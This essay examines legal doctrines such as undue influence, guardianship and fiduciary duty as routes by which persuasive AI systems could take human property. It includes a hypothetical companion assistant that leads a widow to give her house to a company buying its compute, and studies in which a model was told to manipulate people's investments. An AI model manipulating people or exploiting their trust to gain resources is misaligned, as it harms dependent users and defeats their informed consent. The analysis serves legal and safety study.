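# Undue influence, manipulation and guardianship as ways of taking human property

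## How property changes hands without force

People can lose property without theft, violence or open confiscation. A widow signs her house over to the nephew who manages her affairs. A farmer sells a field to a buyer who knows that a railway is coming. A judge finds a man unable to handle money and puts his savings under someone else's control. The paperwork is often in order, and the owner may have signed it willingly. English judges have been deciding when to undo such transfers since at least 1807, and they and American judges have developed doctrines such as undue influence, incapacity and breach of fiduciary duty.

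Those rules developed largely around people who were old, ill, young or dependent on someone else, but they may come to matter for a much larger group. Several writers on AI imagine a future in which humans no longer earn wages and live on what they own. They would live among digital minds, which are AI systems or other software minds that act as agents with lasting goals, whether or not they are conscious. Some of those minds might be capable of superhuman persuasion, meaning they could change people's beliefs or actions more reliably than the best human persuaders can. A healthy adult might then be roughly as vulnerable to them as a lonely, confused widower is to a convincing salesman.

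### Living off property among digital minds

Filan's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast conversation with Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, describes one version of this future. People and AIs work side by side for a few decades, because the AIs are better at some jobs and worse at others. By about 2100, the AIs do all the work. People own land and companies, live on the proceeds and buy what the AIs make. The AIs have the right to earn wages, make contracts and hold any property a person can hold. Assadi expects them to end up with most of the world's property almost regardless of what governments do, because they will earn more than humans and invest what they earn.

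Forecasts differ on how comfortably humans would live. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on the slow loss of human influence, describes a case in which labour's share of the economy falls towards zero while people stay well off through investments, state payments or a basic income. The reading-group post *Superintelligence 18* quotes a bleaker passage from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, in which most humans are "idle rentiers" scraping by on savings. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out that software copies quickly and cheaply, so digital minds could soon vastly outnumber humans, and that these minds could think thousands of times faster. They also suggest that humans could do very well on 0.01% of all resources, since the total would be so large. Property would still matter in any of these worlds. *By default capital will matter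 more than ever after AGI* argues that many parties trading finite goods will need prices and money, unless a single AI system plans the whole economy.

Human owners' share of capital would shrink even if nobody took advantage of them. The blog post *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) supposes that humans start with all the capital and that 1% of the value leaks to AIs in each round of growth. The human share after *n* rounds is then 0.99 to the power *n*, which falls below half at the 69th round. According to the post, the real leak, both in the Industrial Revolution and today, is probably more than half, in which case a few rounds are enough.

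Dilution of this sort leaves every owner with what they had, as when a family keeps its farm while the rest of the economy outgrows it. Losing the farm is a separate danger. *Superintelligence 18* mentions it in passing, saying that humans with investments should do well if they do not have too much of their property stolen or "artfully manouvered away", and rates the risk as fairly small.

Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that AIs can be expected to leave human property alone, because an AI that joined in expropriating humans would have to wonder whether it might be next. The argument does not depend on future humans being like pensioners. Fear of setting a precedent is a reason against confiscation, but a much weaker reason against buying a farm cheaply or accepting one as a gift, because both leave the rules of property unchanged.

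### Four routes

The simplest route is a gift. For example, an elderly man might sign his flat over to the carer who visits him every day, using a deed that appears valid. The taker needs only the owner's goodwill, which a superhuman persuader would be unusually good at winning.

A sale on bad terms also needs the owner's signature, but it depends more on the buyer's knowledge than on the owner's affection. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* gives an example from the Industrial Revolution. An industrialist looking for a factory site knows what a factory would earn there, while the landowner, who understands farming, does not. Contract law mostly upholds such a sale if the buyer doesn't lie. The same post predicts that the gap will widen for shareholders in companies run by AIs, because the managers would know more than their investors, think faster and work in industries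 the investors could barely follow. Such shareholders would have little idea what a fair price for their shares would be.

Guardianship does not require the owner's consent. Somebody asks a court to find the owner incapable, and if the court does so, a guardian it appoints decides what happens to the money. A taker therefore has to convince the judge, the doctor who writes the assessment and perhaps the family, instead of the owner. A digital mind would not need to invent evidence, because almost any human's financial decisions would look poor next to its own investment record. A court that slipped into using that comparison could find almost anyone unfit.

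A state can do the same to a whole group by statute or administrative rule, without a hearing for each person. Governments in the United States and Australia took control of Indigenous people's land and wages on such grounds. For digital minds, the nearest argument comes from Shulman and Bostrom, who observe that under ordinary democratic principles a large digital majority would be entitled to political control, including control over the system of property rights. They are writing about votes, but a legislature that can rewrite property law can also rewrite the test of who is fit to manage property, and it could do so sincerely believing that humans needed the help.

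These routes can overlap. A guardian may sell a ward's land on bad terms, and someone who has received one gift may later ask the court for control of the giver's remaining property.

### The legal terms

To consent is to agree freely and with adequate knowledge. A woman who reads the price on a second-hand car, considers it overnight and pays has consented to the purchase. The textbook chapter *Real Assent* adds that she must have capacity, the legal ability to make the decision, which can be lacking because of infancy, intoxication or insanity. Courts usually judge capacity by whether a person can understand the particular decision and weigh it. A man with moderate dementia may have the capacity to buy groceries but not to sell his house.

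Fraud is deception that draws someone into a deal, as when a car dealer winds back the odometer. Duress is a threat that leaves someone no real choice, as when a man signs away his share of the family shop because his brother has threatened to break his legs. Undue influence is harder to define. Roughly, it is pressure or persuasion, usually within a relationship of trust, that replaces the owner's own judgment. In an English case of 1881, an impoverished father got his inexperienced children to pledge property due to them under their parents' marriage settlement as security for his mortgage debts. The judge found for the children without direct evidence that the father had pressed them.

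The other terms describe people who look after someone else's property. A fiduciary must by law act in another person's interest instead of their own. A daughter who pays her father's bills under a power of attorney is a fiduciary, and she may not lend herself his savings. The CFPB, the US regulator for consumer finance, publishes guides for relatives who take on such roles. Its trustee guide, *Managing Someone Else's Money*, uses the example of Rose, who is well but worries that she will fall ill, so she signs a living trust and chooses a trustee. A trustee holds legal title to property for someone else's benefit, so Rose transfers her savings and her house to the trustee, who manages them for her. The guide for guardians, also titled *Managing Someone Else's Money* (2025), uses the example of Martin, who may no longer be able to make decisions about his money. A court holds a hearing and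 appoints a guardian of his property (called a conservator in some American states), possibly over his objection.

*Undue Influence*, a short guide to elder law, distinguishes capacity and consent, which mainly concern the owner's ability to understand and process information, from undue influence, which concerns the owner's relationship with someone else. A doctor who tests an owner's memory and reasoning learns nothing about the other party's skill at persuasion. An owner could pass every such test and still be unable to resist a digital mind that persuades far better than any human.

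### Why a signed transfer can come undone

A signature is evidence that the owner agreed, but courts may also ask how the agreement came about. The leading modern English statement of the law is in the House of Lords' *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge (AP)* (2001), which dealt with eight appeals about wives who had pledged their share of the family home for their husbands' business or personal debts. Lord Nicholls began by noting that people try to persuade each other all the time and that the law objects only to certain means. A judge must examine "how the intention was produced". If someone produced it by unacceptable means, the court will not let the transaction stand, even if the owner fully intended it and understood its consequences.

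This sounds as though the consent was a sham, but older writers were careful to deny that. Williams, in *Of Duress And Undue Influence*, insists that the party under pressure really does consent, and only would not have done so as a free agent. The contract is therefore voidable. In the definition that Lehman and Phelps, in *Voidable*, give, a voidable contract is valid and binding until the party with the right to escape it takes some step to do so. (Textbooks differ about duress. LibreTexts' *Duress and Undue Influence* treats an agreement made under duress as void, with no legal effect at all, where Williams has it as voidable.)

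The remedy therefore works only if someone seeks it. The widow has to realise what the nephew did, want the house back and go to court. If she still adores him, she will do nothing, and the house stays his unless a relative or an executor takes up the matter. Lasting persuasion would make a challenge even less likely. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, worry about self-protecting changes of motive, which leave a person unwilling to reverse them. If a digital mind changed an owner in this way, the owner would have the legal right to undo the gift but would never use it.

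The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes manipulation, which works without a person's full awareness or understanding, from rational persuasion, which uses honest argument so that the person authentically endorses the new belief. It treats telling harmful manipulation from legitimate influence as a hard problem. Suppose a digital mind tells a competent owner only the truth, makes no threat, and picks from thousands of true considerations the ones most likely to persuade that owner to sell. Fraud, duress and incapacity would not apply. Undue influence might, if a court found a relationship that gave the digital mind some hold over the owner, but a single well-judged conversation may not amount to one.

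### Protection and control

Parliament could have protected the wives in *Etridge* by forbidding anyone to pledge a home for a spouse's debts, but this would also have stopped couples from raising money on what is often their only large asset. Lord Nicholls, whom Estates Gazette quotes, thought that homeowners must surely be free to use their houses in that way, for a husband's business or anything else. The judges instead set minimum requirements that a lender could follow in practice. Lord Bingham admitted that these would reduce the risk of coercion without eliminating it. The House of Lords accepted that some wives would still sign under pressure and lose their homes, so that the decision could stay with the owner.

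Guardianship, by contrast, takes away Martin's power to give away his savings, so no salesman can talk him out of them. But his guardian can now spend them, and Martin can no longer prevent this by refusing. English judges recognise this danger. They presume, without allowing any proof to the contrary, that a guardian had influence over the ward, as they do for trustee and beneficiary and a few other relationships. A guardian is well placed to exploit the ward, but removing the guardian's powers would leave the ward exposed to people like the salesman again.

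The same difficulty arises in proposals for dealing with superhuman persuasion. Bostrom and Shulman list stricter standards of informed consent, special interfaces, early limits on the use of extreme persuasive abilities, and "guardian AIs" to accompany people when they deal with such systems. A guardian AI would have to filter what its owner hears and perhaps delay what its owner signs. Bostrom and Shulman acknowledge that humans would find it hard to verify that an AI was trustworthy even when it was. Someone who could not resist the persuader would then depend on a second system that they could not check. Limits on the persuader seem better in this respect because they take no decision away from the owner. However, they also need an enforcer and would deprive people of some good advice.

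### From human cases to digital minds

Cases of exploitation among humans show weaknesses in legal protections that don't depend on the taker being human. A remedy that the victim must start will fail when the victim is content. A bank clerk told to look for frightened customers will miss a cheerful victim. A court that supervises a guardian by reading the guardian's own accounts will see only what the guardian chooses to include.

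Human cases can't show how often these safeguards would fail against a far abler taker. The recorded cases are those that somebody discovered, often because the taker was greedy or careless. Human exploiters are also few and slow compared with a population of digital minds that could approach every owner repeatedly for decades. Bostrom and Shulman similarly argue that if wars and expropriations kept occurring at their historical intervals but on digital timescales, a human would have to survive an implausible number of them in one lifetime.

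Other reasons point to a lower rate. Owners could have digital advisers of their own, and Bostrom and Shulman expect personal AI assistants to help people evaluate arguments that other AIs make. Digital minds might also have less motive than a nephew with gambling debts who badly needs his aunt's house. In an economy where humans hold 0.01% of the resources, a digital mind may have little use for the house.

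## Undue influence, from Allcard v Skinner to AI companions

The doctrine of undue influence is the legal protection for owners that comes closest to covering someone who takes property by persuasion alone. Lawyers trace its modern form to Allcard v Skinner, a Victorian dispute between an heiress and a convent.

### The heiress and the convent

In 1868 Miss Allcard, then 26, inherited money from her father, and her priest introduced her to the Sisters of the Poor, an Anglican charitable sisterhood in London. *Allcard v Skinner* (Allen, 2022) recounts that she joined formally in 1870 and took on a vow of poverty and a rule of obedience to the Mother Superior, Miss Skinner. Under the rules, a sister had to treat the superior's voice as the voice of God and could not seek outside advice without the superior's consent. From 1871 Allcard handed over large sums of money and railway stock. Skinner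 spent the money on the sisterhood's religious and charitable work, as both women had agreed, and kept nothing for herself.

Allcard left the sisterhood in 1879 to become a Roman Catholic. In 1885 she sued to recover gifts worth £10,171 (about £1.35 million in 2020 money). Kekewich, the trial judge, found for Skinner. He thought that Allcard had made up her mind freely when she first learned of the sisterhood's rules, and that her brother, a barrister, had given her good advice. The Spectator, reporting the result in February 1887, described her as unusually intelligent and well aware of what she had done. It complained that the law was unfairly suspicious of religious influence.

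Allcard appealed over two gifts of railway stock she had made in 1874. In *Allcard v. Skinner* (July 1887), the Court of Appeal accepted that nobody had pressured her. Lord Justice Lindley found no influence beyond what went with Skinner's position and admitted that it was "going a long way" to let a willing enthusiast undo her own gifts. The judges still presumed that undue influence lay behind the gifts, and held that Skinner had failed to prove otherwise.

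Lindley explained that Skinner had the burden of proof because people who abuse that kind of position rarely leave evidence, so a rule that made the giver prove the abuse would protect almost nobody. Lord Justice Cotton added that the court was acting on public policy, to stop people from abusing such relationships, rather than punishing a wrongful act. Lord Justice Bowen thought Allcard remained free to give away whatever she liked, and that the restriction fell on the conscience of the person who received the gift.

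Whether Allcard had independent advice mattered a great deal in the case. Her brother had advised her before some of the earlier gifts, but Bowen thought the court should look at her position when she made the gift in dispute. By 1874 she was living under a rule that kept outside advisers away. Lindley said an independent person could have told her that her vows had no legal force, and that if she gave everything away and later left, she would not get it back. She never had that advice, so nobody could know what she would have done with it.

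She still lost the case. The pressure ended when she left the sisterhood, and Lindley thought she could have reclaimed her property then. She waited six years, until she needed money and another former sister had recovered hers. Courts expect people to ask for this kind of remedy promptly, and they may treat a long silence after the influence ends as acceptance of the gift.

### How the presumption works

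The judges in *Allcard* distinguished two kinds of case. In the first, actual undue influence, the person who wants the property back must prove that the other side did something improper to get it. Examples in *Undue Influence Inter Vivos and the Elderly* (Burns, 2002) include threats of prosecution and the deliberate concealment of vital information. Such conduct is hard to prove because it mostly happens in private.

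A claimant without such proof can instead rely on the presumption of undue influence if she establishes two facts. One is that she placed trust and confidence in the recipient. Judges assume this between guardian and ward, solicitor and client, doctor and patient, religious adviser and follower, and parent and young child. Other claimants have to prove it from the history of the relationship. An elderly parent who gave property to an adult child has to prove it too, because the courts have long regarded such gifts as natural.

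The other fact is a transfer that calls for an explanation. Lindley asked whether a gift was too large to be explained by friendship, charity or other "ordinary motives". Giving a nurse a house would call for an explanation in a way that giving her a box of chocolates would not. Once the claimant proves both facts, the burden shifts to the recipient, who must show that the giver acted only after "full, free and informed thought".

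This can defeat a recipient who never asked for anything, as it did in *Hammond v Osborn* (England and Wales Court of Appeal, 2002). Dennis Pritler, a retired teacher of 72, lived alone in Essex. In 1998 a neighbour, Susan Osborn, found him clinging to railings outside a supermarket and began to shop and cook for him. He offered her his savings several times, and she politely said nothing. In September 1999, from a hospital bed, he told her where to find the papers and asked her to cash in his investments and keep the money. She did so with her son's help. The gift came to £297,005, about 92% of Pritler's liquid assets, and the sales exposed him to a tax bill of nearly £50,000. He died that November, and a cousin sued.

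The trial judge believed Osborn and found that the gift had been entirely Pritler's idea and that Pritler had understood he was making a gift. The Court of Appeal accepted both findings but still set the gift aside. Osborn had never told Pritler how much he was giving or what he would have left, and nobody had advised him. Lord Justice Ward quoted a textbook's statement that the problem "is not lack of understanding but lack of independence".

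Osborn had behaved suspiciously afterwards, when she told the family's solicitor that she had no papers. Other recipients have lost after behaving less suspiciously. Estates Gazette's *Pesticcio v Huet and others* reports a failed appeal by a woman who stressed that nobody had accused her of wrongdoing. The judges held that this made no difference. Allen describes an Australian case, *Hartigan*, in which a follower of Hare Krishna gave her family home to the founders of a religious community after reading scripture about giving. The judge set the gift aside even though the founders had told her that it was too large and that she had misunderstood their teaching.

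The usual way to rebut the presumption is to prove that the giver had independent advice, meaning advice from someone who owes nothing to the recipient. A solicitor's signature is not conclusive, because a giver may fully understand the advice and still be under the recipient's influence. The court therefore asks whether the advice had an "emancipating effect", the phrase used in *Moursi v Doherty* (2019).

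Scholars disagree about what justifies the doctrine, and Burns sets out the two main positions. Peter Birks and Chin Nyuk Yin hold that the court protects a giver who has become too dependent to manage her own affairs. Rick Bigwood holds that it acts against exploitation, which includes passively accepting a gift without making sure that the giver acted independently. The House of Lords avoided choosing between them in *Etridge*, the case about wives who had pledged their homes. Burns thinks the choice affects who wins, since excessive dependence is usually harder to prove than exploitation.

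### Pressure without a relationship

American courts have also dealt with undue influence between people who had no special relationship. In June 1964 police in California arrested Donald Odorizzi, a schoolteacher, on charges of homosexual activity. He had just been questioned and released on bail, and had not slept for 40 hours, when his school's principal and the district superintendent came to his apartment. By his account, they told him that they had his interests at heart, that there was no time to see a lawyer, and that they would dismiss him and publicise the arrest if he did not resign immediately. He signed his resignation, and a court dismissed the charges in July.

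In the California Courts of Appeal's *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966), the judges decided only that he could take his claim to trial. They ruled out duress, because the district had a right to start proceedings against him, and they also rejected his claims of fraud and mistake. That left undue influence. California's Civil Code defines this to include taking "an unfair advantage of another's weakness of mind", or a grossly oppressive and unfair advantage of someone's necessities or distress. The judges described it as persuasion that overcomes the will "without convincing the judgment". They listed seven signs, of which a typical case shows several:

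1. The discussion takes place at an unusual or inappropriate time.
2. The parties complete the deal in an unusual place.
3. The persuader insists on finishing at once.
4. The persuader lays great stress on the dangers of delay.
5. Several persuaders work on one person.
6. The person has no adviser of their own present.
7. The persuader says that there is no time to consult a lawyer or financial adviser.

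Ordinary salesmanship is still lawful under this test. A woman who buys a dress because the saleswoman used all her wiles has to keep it. But the judges also reasoned that a person of normal strength who faces "extraordinary force" is as badly matched as a weak person who faces ordinary force. They conceded that few courts had ruled against someone who persuaded without misrepresenting anything.

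Maine's legislators took the other approach and widened the list of relationships. Under the Maine Legislature's *MRS Title 33, §1022. Undue influence*, a court presumes undue influence when an elderly person who depends on others transfers land, or makes a major transfer of money or goods, for less than full value to someone close. That includes relatives, paid or unpaid carers, people who share the home, friends and neighbours. Pritler's case would have fallen within this rule. The presumption does not arise if independent counsel represented the elderly person in the transfer, whereas an English judge would still ask whether the lawyer's advice had freed the giver from the influence.

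A few other states have "caregiver statutes", under which courts presume that gifts to carers result from undue influence. McWilliam (2024), in *Toward a New Generation of “Caregiver Statutes”*, argues that these statutes have proved useful, although early critics attacked them for restricting people's freedom to leave property as they liked.

### Is the doctrine too vague to keep?

Some scholars think the doctrine does more harm than good, at least for wills. In *Why the Testamentary Doctrine of Undue Influence Should Be Abolished*, Spivack (2010) argues that it is so vague that judges and juries apply their own ideas of a proper family, upholding wills that favour relatives and striking down those that favour a friend, a carer or an unmarried partner. Spivack draws on earlier work by Melanie Leslie, who found that courts protect socially approved ways of leaving property, and by Ray Madoff,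 who concluded that the doctrine's real function is to keep wealth in families. She also thinks the search for a wholly independent will rests on bad psychology, since people form their wishes in relationships.

Her main example involves an unsympathetic beneficiary, Roger Jacobs. He befriended Rose Lakatosh, an elderly woman living alone in Pennsylvania, and visited her once or twice a day. She gave him a power of attorney and left him all but $1,000 of her $268,000 estate. He used the power to move about $128,000 to himself and a girlfriend, while Lakatosh ended up living in squalor. A court struck down the will after her death. Spivack points out that the doctrine did not protect Lakatosh while Jacobs was robbing her. It then benefited relatives who had largely abandoned her, at the expense of a man she had called an "angel of mercy".

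David Horton and Reid Weisbord replied in 2024 that newer statutes were changing how the doctrine works. In *The New Undue Influence*, an ACTEC Foundation podcast on their research, they describe three changes in California: special presumptions against carers and against lawyers who draft wills, civil claims for elder abuse, and double damages plus legal fees when the influencer acted in bad faith. They searched 6,817 probate and trust matters and found 175 disputes about undue influence. Only nine reached a verdict, and the person challenging the gift won one of them. No challenger in the sample collected the new remedies.

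The effect showed up in the 57 settlements whose terms Horton and Weisbord could read. They compared what each challenger received with what a complete win at trial would have brought. According to Tom Simmons's review in Jotwell, challengers who invoked the new rules got 51.9% of that amount on average, against 31.5% for those who relied on the old doctrine alone. Relatives did no better than other challengers, which counts against the charge of favouring families.

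Simmons may be right that the new rules are working, but people with strong evidence of bad faith are presumably more likely to allege it, so stronger cases could explain some of the gap. The finding about families also doesn't refute the claim of bias, since it comes from a small number of disputes in two counties around San Francisco Bay. If the old bias survives anywhere, it would appear in cases about gifts to AI companions. A judge who finds it absurd to love a chatbot may undo such a gift without looking very hard at whether the giver meant it.

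### A house for the assistant's company

Suppose Helen, a healthy widow of 68, has talked to an AI assistant every evening for three years. It pays her bills, argues with her insurers and remembers her late husband's jokes. It also manages a small company that lets out houses and spends the rent on computing power for the assistant. Helen offers to give the company her house, which is most of what she owns, if she can live there for life. The assistant thanks her, tells her to think about it for a month and suggests she see a lawyer. A year after she signs, a software update changes the assistant's manner, Helen loses interest in it, and she wants the house back.

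Helen can sue the company, because it holds the title and a court can order it to return the house. The judge need not decide what kind of thing the assistant is. Giving the house to a sister company would not protect the company. Kekewich said in *Allcard* that, had he found undue influence, he would have ordered even innocent holders to return the property if they had no better right to it than the original recipient.

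She would then have to prove a relationship of trust. The facts look strong, since the assistant ran her finances and was her main company. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) notes that such systems can adapt to a user's personality and tastes, which may increase their influence. Helen might also have better evidence than most claimants. Horton and Weisbord point out that challengers usually have to reconstruct a long relationship after one of the two people has died, but Helen's chat logs could contain three years of hers word for word, if she can get them.

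The legal difficulty is that she trusted a piece of software. Paterson and Bant (2026) raise this problem in *The undue influence of AI assistants, agents and companions*. Courts have generally applied the doctrine to influence between humans, while an AI, on their account, is not sentient and pursues purposes set by humans. Natalie Skead had already asked in Faculti's *Algorithmic contracts and the equitable doctrine of undue influence* (2021) whether the doctrine could adapt to people's reliance on algorithms.

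On Birks and Chin's view, the doctrine could adapt fairly easily, because a judge can find that Helen was dependent whatever the assistant is. On Bigwood's view, the judge needs to find an exploiter, and would probably have to treat the company as one because it kept the house without making sure that Helen had acted independently.

A gift of most of her wealth plainly calls for an explanation. An assistant that instead accepted a few hundred pounds a month for twenty years could avoid the need for one, because each payment would be small enough to pass as ordinary affection. Some scholars whom Allen cites would drop the requirement that a gift call for an explanation, arguing that a recipient who abuses trust to get a small gift does the same wrong as one who gets a large gift that way.

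The burden now falls on the company, and the assistant's good behaviour is a weak defence. The assistant never asked for the house, but Susan Osborn had not asked either. It gave honest warnings, as the Hare Krishna community had. Helen does not have to prove that the assistant intended anything, because the presumption applies without proof of a wrongful act. Intent would matter if she claimed actual undue influence, or double damages for bad faith in California. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) argues that courts could treat an AI's conduct as intentional for particular doctrines of this kind without granting it personhood or moral standing.

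The company might win by showing that Helen had independent advice. Suppose a good lawyer spends two hours with her and explains the tax, the risk and the cost of care in old age. She answers every point sensibly, because the assistant has gone over the same points with her for months. A judge could easily conclude that she acted freely. Pritler's gift failed partly because Osborn never thought of getting him advice. A superhuman persuader would send the owner to an honest lawyer once it predicted with high confidence that the lawyer could no longer change her mind.

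It isn't obvious that another AI could be the "independent and qualified person" whom Lord Hailsham described in 1929 as the ideal adviser. Even if software can fit that description, Helen's second AI might run on the same model as the first, come from the same firm, or have been recommended by her assistant. A judge can ask whether a solicitor has ever acted for the other side, and can similarly check whether two AI systems share a developer, but it may be impossible for any court to check whether they share goals.

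Without the relationship, Helen would have to rely on the approach in *Odorizzi*, and she would struggle to make her case. The assistant did not hurry her or warn her against delay, and it encouraged her to see a lawyer. An evening conversation at home was the normal time and place for their business. The judges' remark about extraordinary force describes pressure that overcomes the will without convincing the judgment. The assistant convinced Helen's judgment, so the remark does not apply, though it sounds like a description of a superhuman persuader. A digital mind that is better at persuasion has less need for the tactics listed in *Odorizzi*.

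Maine's statute would help Helen less than it would have helped Pritler. She is healthy and may not count as dependent on others. The statute's list of relationships includes friends and carers, but it was written with people in mind. Its provision on gifts to organisations covers a transfer made mainly because a confidant is a member, owner or employee of the organisation, or for the confidant's benefit. The assistant is not a member, owner or employee of the company, although a court might stretch "benefit" to cover its computing power. If Helen took a lawyer with her, the presumption would not arise.

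Helen wants to sue only because the update ended her attachment to the assistant. If she had stayed attached, any claim would probably have fallen to her heirs, as it did to Pritler's cousin.

### Duties on the company behind the AI

Another approach is to regulate the firm that supplies the assistant, before any gift takes place. Marks, in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (2026), argues that courts should sometimes treat a deployer, the company that offers an AI system to users, as a fiduciary. An earlier proposal to treat digital platforms as "information fiduciaries" never took hold. Marks thinks it failed because people do not delegate decisions to a search engine or rely on it as they would on an adviser. AI systems marketed as advisers, therapists and companions do invite that kind of trust. A deployer would owe duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality depending on how it markets and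 designs the system, how the system presents itself and how people actually use it. Loyalty would rule out self-dealing, kickbacks and the exploitation of emotional reliance, and the firm could not use its terms of service to avoid its duties. Marks believes that courts can begin imposing these duties now, without new legislation.

*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) similarly concludes that a developer who designs a system to express concern for users and invite their reliance has undertaken to act for them. On this view, a general-purpose assistant that someone has used for months and entrusted with personal details would already count as such a system.

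If Helen's deployer also owned the company that got her house, it would clearly have broken its duty of loyalty. The case is harder if the assistant set up the company to pursue its own goals and the deployer earned nothing. Helen could then complain only that the deployer had been careless. Lange leaves aside open-weight models, which users can download and run themselves, and a digital mind that paid for its own computing might have no deployer. These proposals therefore suit today's commercial products better than independent digital minds.

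The European Union has gone further and banned some manipulation. Article 5 of its AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the objective or effect of distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the techniques appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Because it covers effects as well as objectives, it can apply where nobody can prove that a system was meant to distort behaviour. A neighbouring clause forbids exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and breaches can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

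Helen's assistant might still escape it. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, accepts that the Act covers harm that builds up over time, but doubts that it will prevent harm from months or years of conversations that each seem insignificant. Telling users that they are talking to a machine may not help either, because growing evidence cited by Krook suggests that such labels can deepen trust. *Ethical and Legal complexities of regulating companion chatbots* also finds the Act poorly suited to harms that emerge gradually from a relationship. Goutbeek (2026), of the European Policy Centre, considers existing EU rules on AI companions insufficient and makes three proposals for a planned Digital Fairness Act.

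American states have mostly addressed other dangers. Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment* lists rules in New York, Utah and California on disclosure, self-harm and the protection of minors. None of these rules would have stopped Helen from signing.

The European ban also contains no procedure for giving a house back. It allows regulators to punish the company, but whether the transfer stands depends on national law. The ban does not apply in Britain, and *AI-Enabled Manipulative Techniques* considers whether a contract signed there under an AI's manipulation would be valid. An English judge would still start from *Allcard* when deciding on a gift like Helen's.

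## Experiments in which AI persuades people to part with money

Helen's case assumes that an AI can lead a healthy adult to give away something valuable. Researchers have begun to test milder versions of this on volunteers. The sums are usually about a pound or a dollar, and in one experiment the AI asked people only to install a phone app.

### Donations to a charity

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence about money. It reports four experiments covering 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people. For the last experiment, the researchers hired 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had collected £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, with prizes of up to £1,000 for the most persuasive. They competed against Claude Opus 4.6, which had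 instructions to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

Each participant chatted with a canvasser or the AI, typically for ten minutes, without knowing which. Participants then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political subject before making the same decision.

Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p and the AI raised it by 21.3p, more than three times as much. The AI's increase adds up to about £325 across the 1,528 people who talked to it. The share of people who gave something was 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and the AI's donors gave 12.9p more on average.

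About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and asked again. They no longer detected an effect from either the AI or the canvassers. A taker who needs only one signature may not mind if the owner's enthusiasm fades, but this makes a legal challenge more likely, because an owner who is no longer persuaded may want the property back, as Miss Allcard did.

### Why the AI beat the experts

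The other three experiments dealt with political opinions, and two examined why the AI had an advantage. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid research time. They moved opinion by 8.3 points relative to a control group, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more.

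Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their improvement was too small to rule out chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points. Across the first two experiments, no individual human persuader's estimate was higher than the AI's average.

Hackenburg and colleagues suspected that the AI won by supplying more information. It wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. They therefore made a version of the AI wait as long as a debater and keep its replies about as short. This version had no lead over the coached debaters, and it made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from about 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of factual claims per conversation accounted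 for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

The number of accurate claims predicted persuasiveness less well, at 75%. Participants were also very poor at detecting false information from their partner. An AI that made many claims could therefore persuade people even if a good share of them were wrong.

The result from the slowed-down AI is strong evidence because the researchers randomly assigned participants to it. But they changed speed and length together, so nobody can say which mattered more. The link between claims and persuasion is only a correlation. The researchers also didn't slow the AI down in the donation experiment, and they cite earlier work in which conversations packed with information did less to make people take political action. The AI may have raised more money for some other reason. Donors thought it did more than the canvassers to help them make a specific plan to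 give, which may be one such reason.

If an AI's main advantage in persuasion is how much it can say, limiting the length and speed of its messages would be a simple way to protect owners. This limit would do less against a superhuman persuader that could work out which single fact would persuade a particular owner, because stating one fact takes only a few words.

### Manipulation and an investment game

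*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* does, but bases the distinction on how each treats people's reasoning. Rational persuasion succeeds only if its facts and reasons survive scrutiny, whereas manipulation deliberately bypasses or weakens people's ability to reason, for example by exploiting their biases or misrepresenting the facts.

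On this definition, manipulation wrongs people even when it fails or leaves them no worse off, because it shows no respect for their ability to decide. The fast-writing AI in the debating experiments is hard to classify. It argued from factual claims, but some were false, and it made them faster than most people could check them.

Akbulut and colleagues, who work at Google and Google DeepMind, ran nine studies of the model Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The studies covered public policy, finance and health. In the finance task, 3,309 people divided an imaginary $1,000 or £1,000 (₹100,000 in India) between a steady fund and a risky one. About a third then read static cards with analysts' arguments that the researchers had chosen to favour one fund. The others chatted with the AI, which promoted one of the funds. The researchers told the AI to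 use manipulative tactics in roughly half of these chats, and in the rest told it only to promote the fund and not to deceive anyone.

Participants then divided the money again and chose whether to stake a bonus of $1 or £1 on their plan. (The paper gives the Indian stake as ₹180 in one place and ₹60 in another.) They believed that a replay of past market data could double or halve the stake, but the researchers explained afterwards that the replay was made up.

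The AI changed many people's plans. Among those who initially preferred the other fund, 35% switched after reading the cards, 62% after talking to the AI given only a goal, and 65% after talking to the one given manipulative instructions. The AI had less effect on what people did with their own money. The table shows the share of participants in each domain who committed some of their bonus, calculated from the paper's counts.

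| What the bonus paid for | Static cards | AI with only a goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stake in their own investment plan | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| A donation to a civic group | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| A trial of a health supplement | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Only the differences in the investment row are too large to be explained by chance. But those participants were backing a plan they had chosen themselves, and the AI gained nothing from it.

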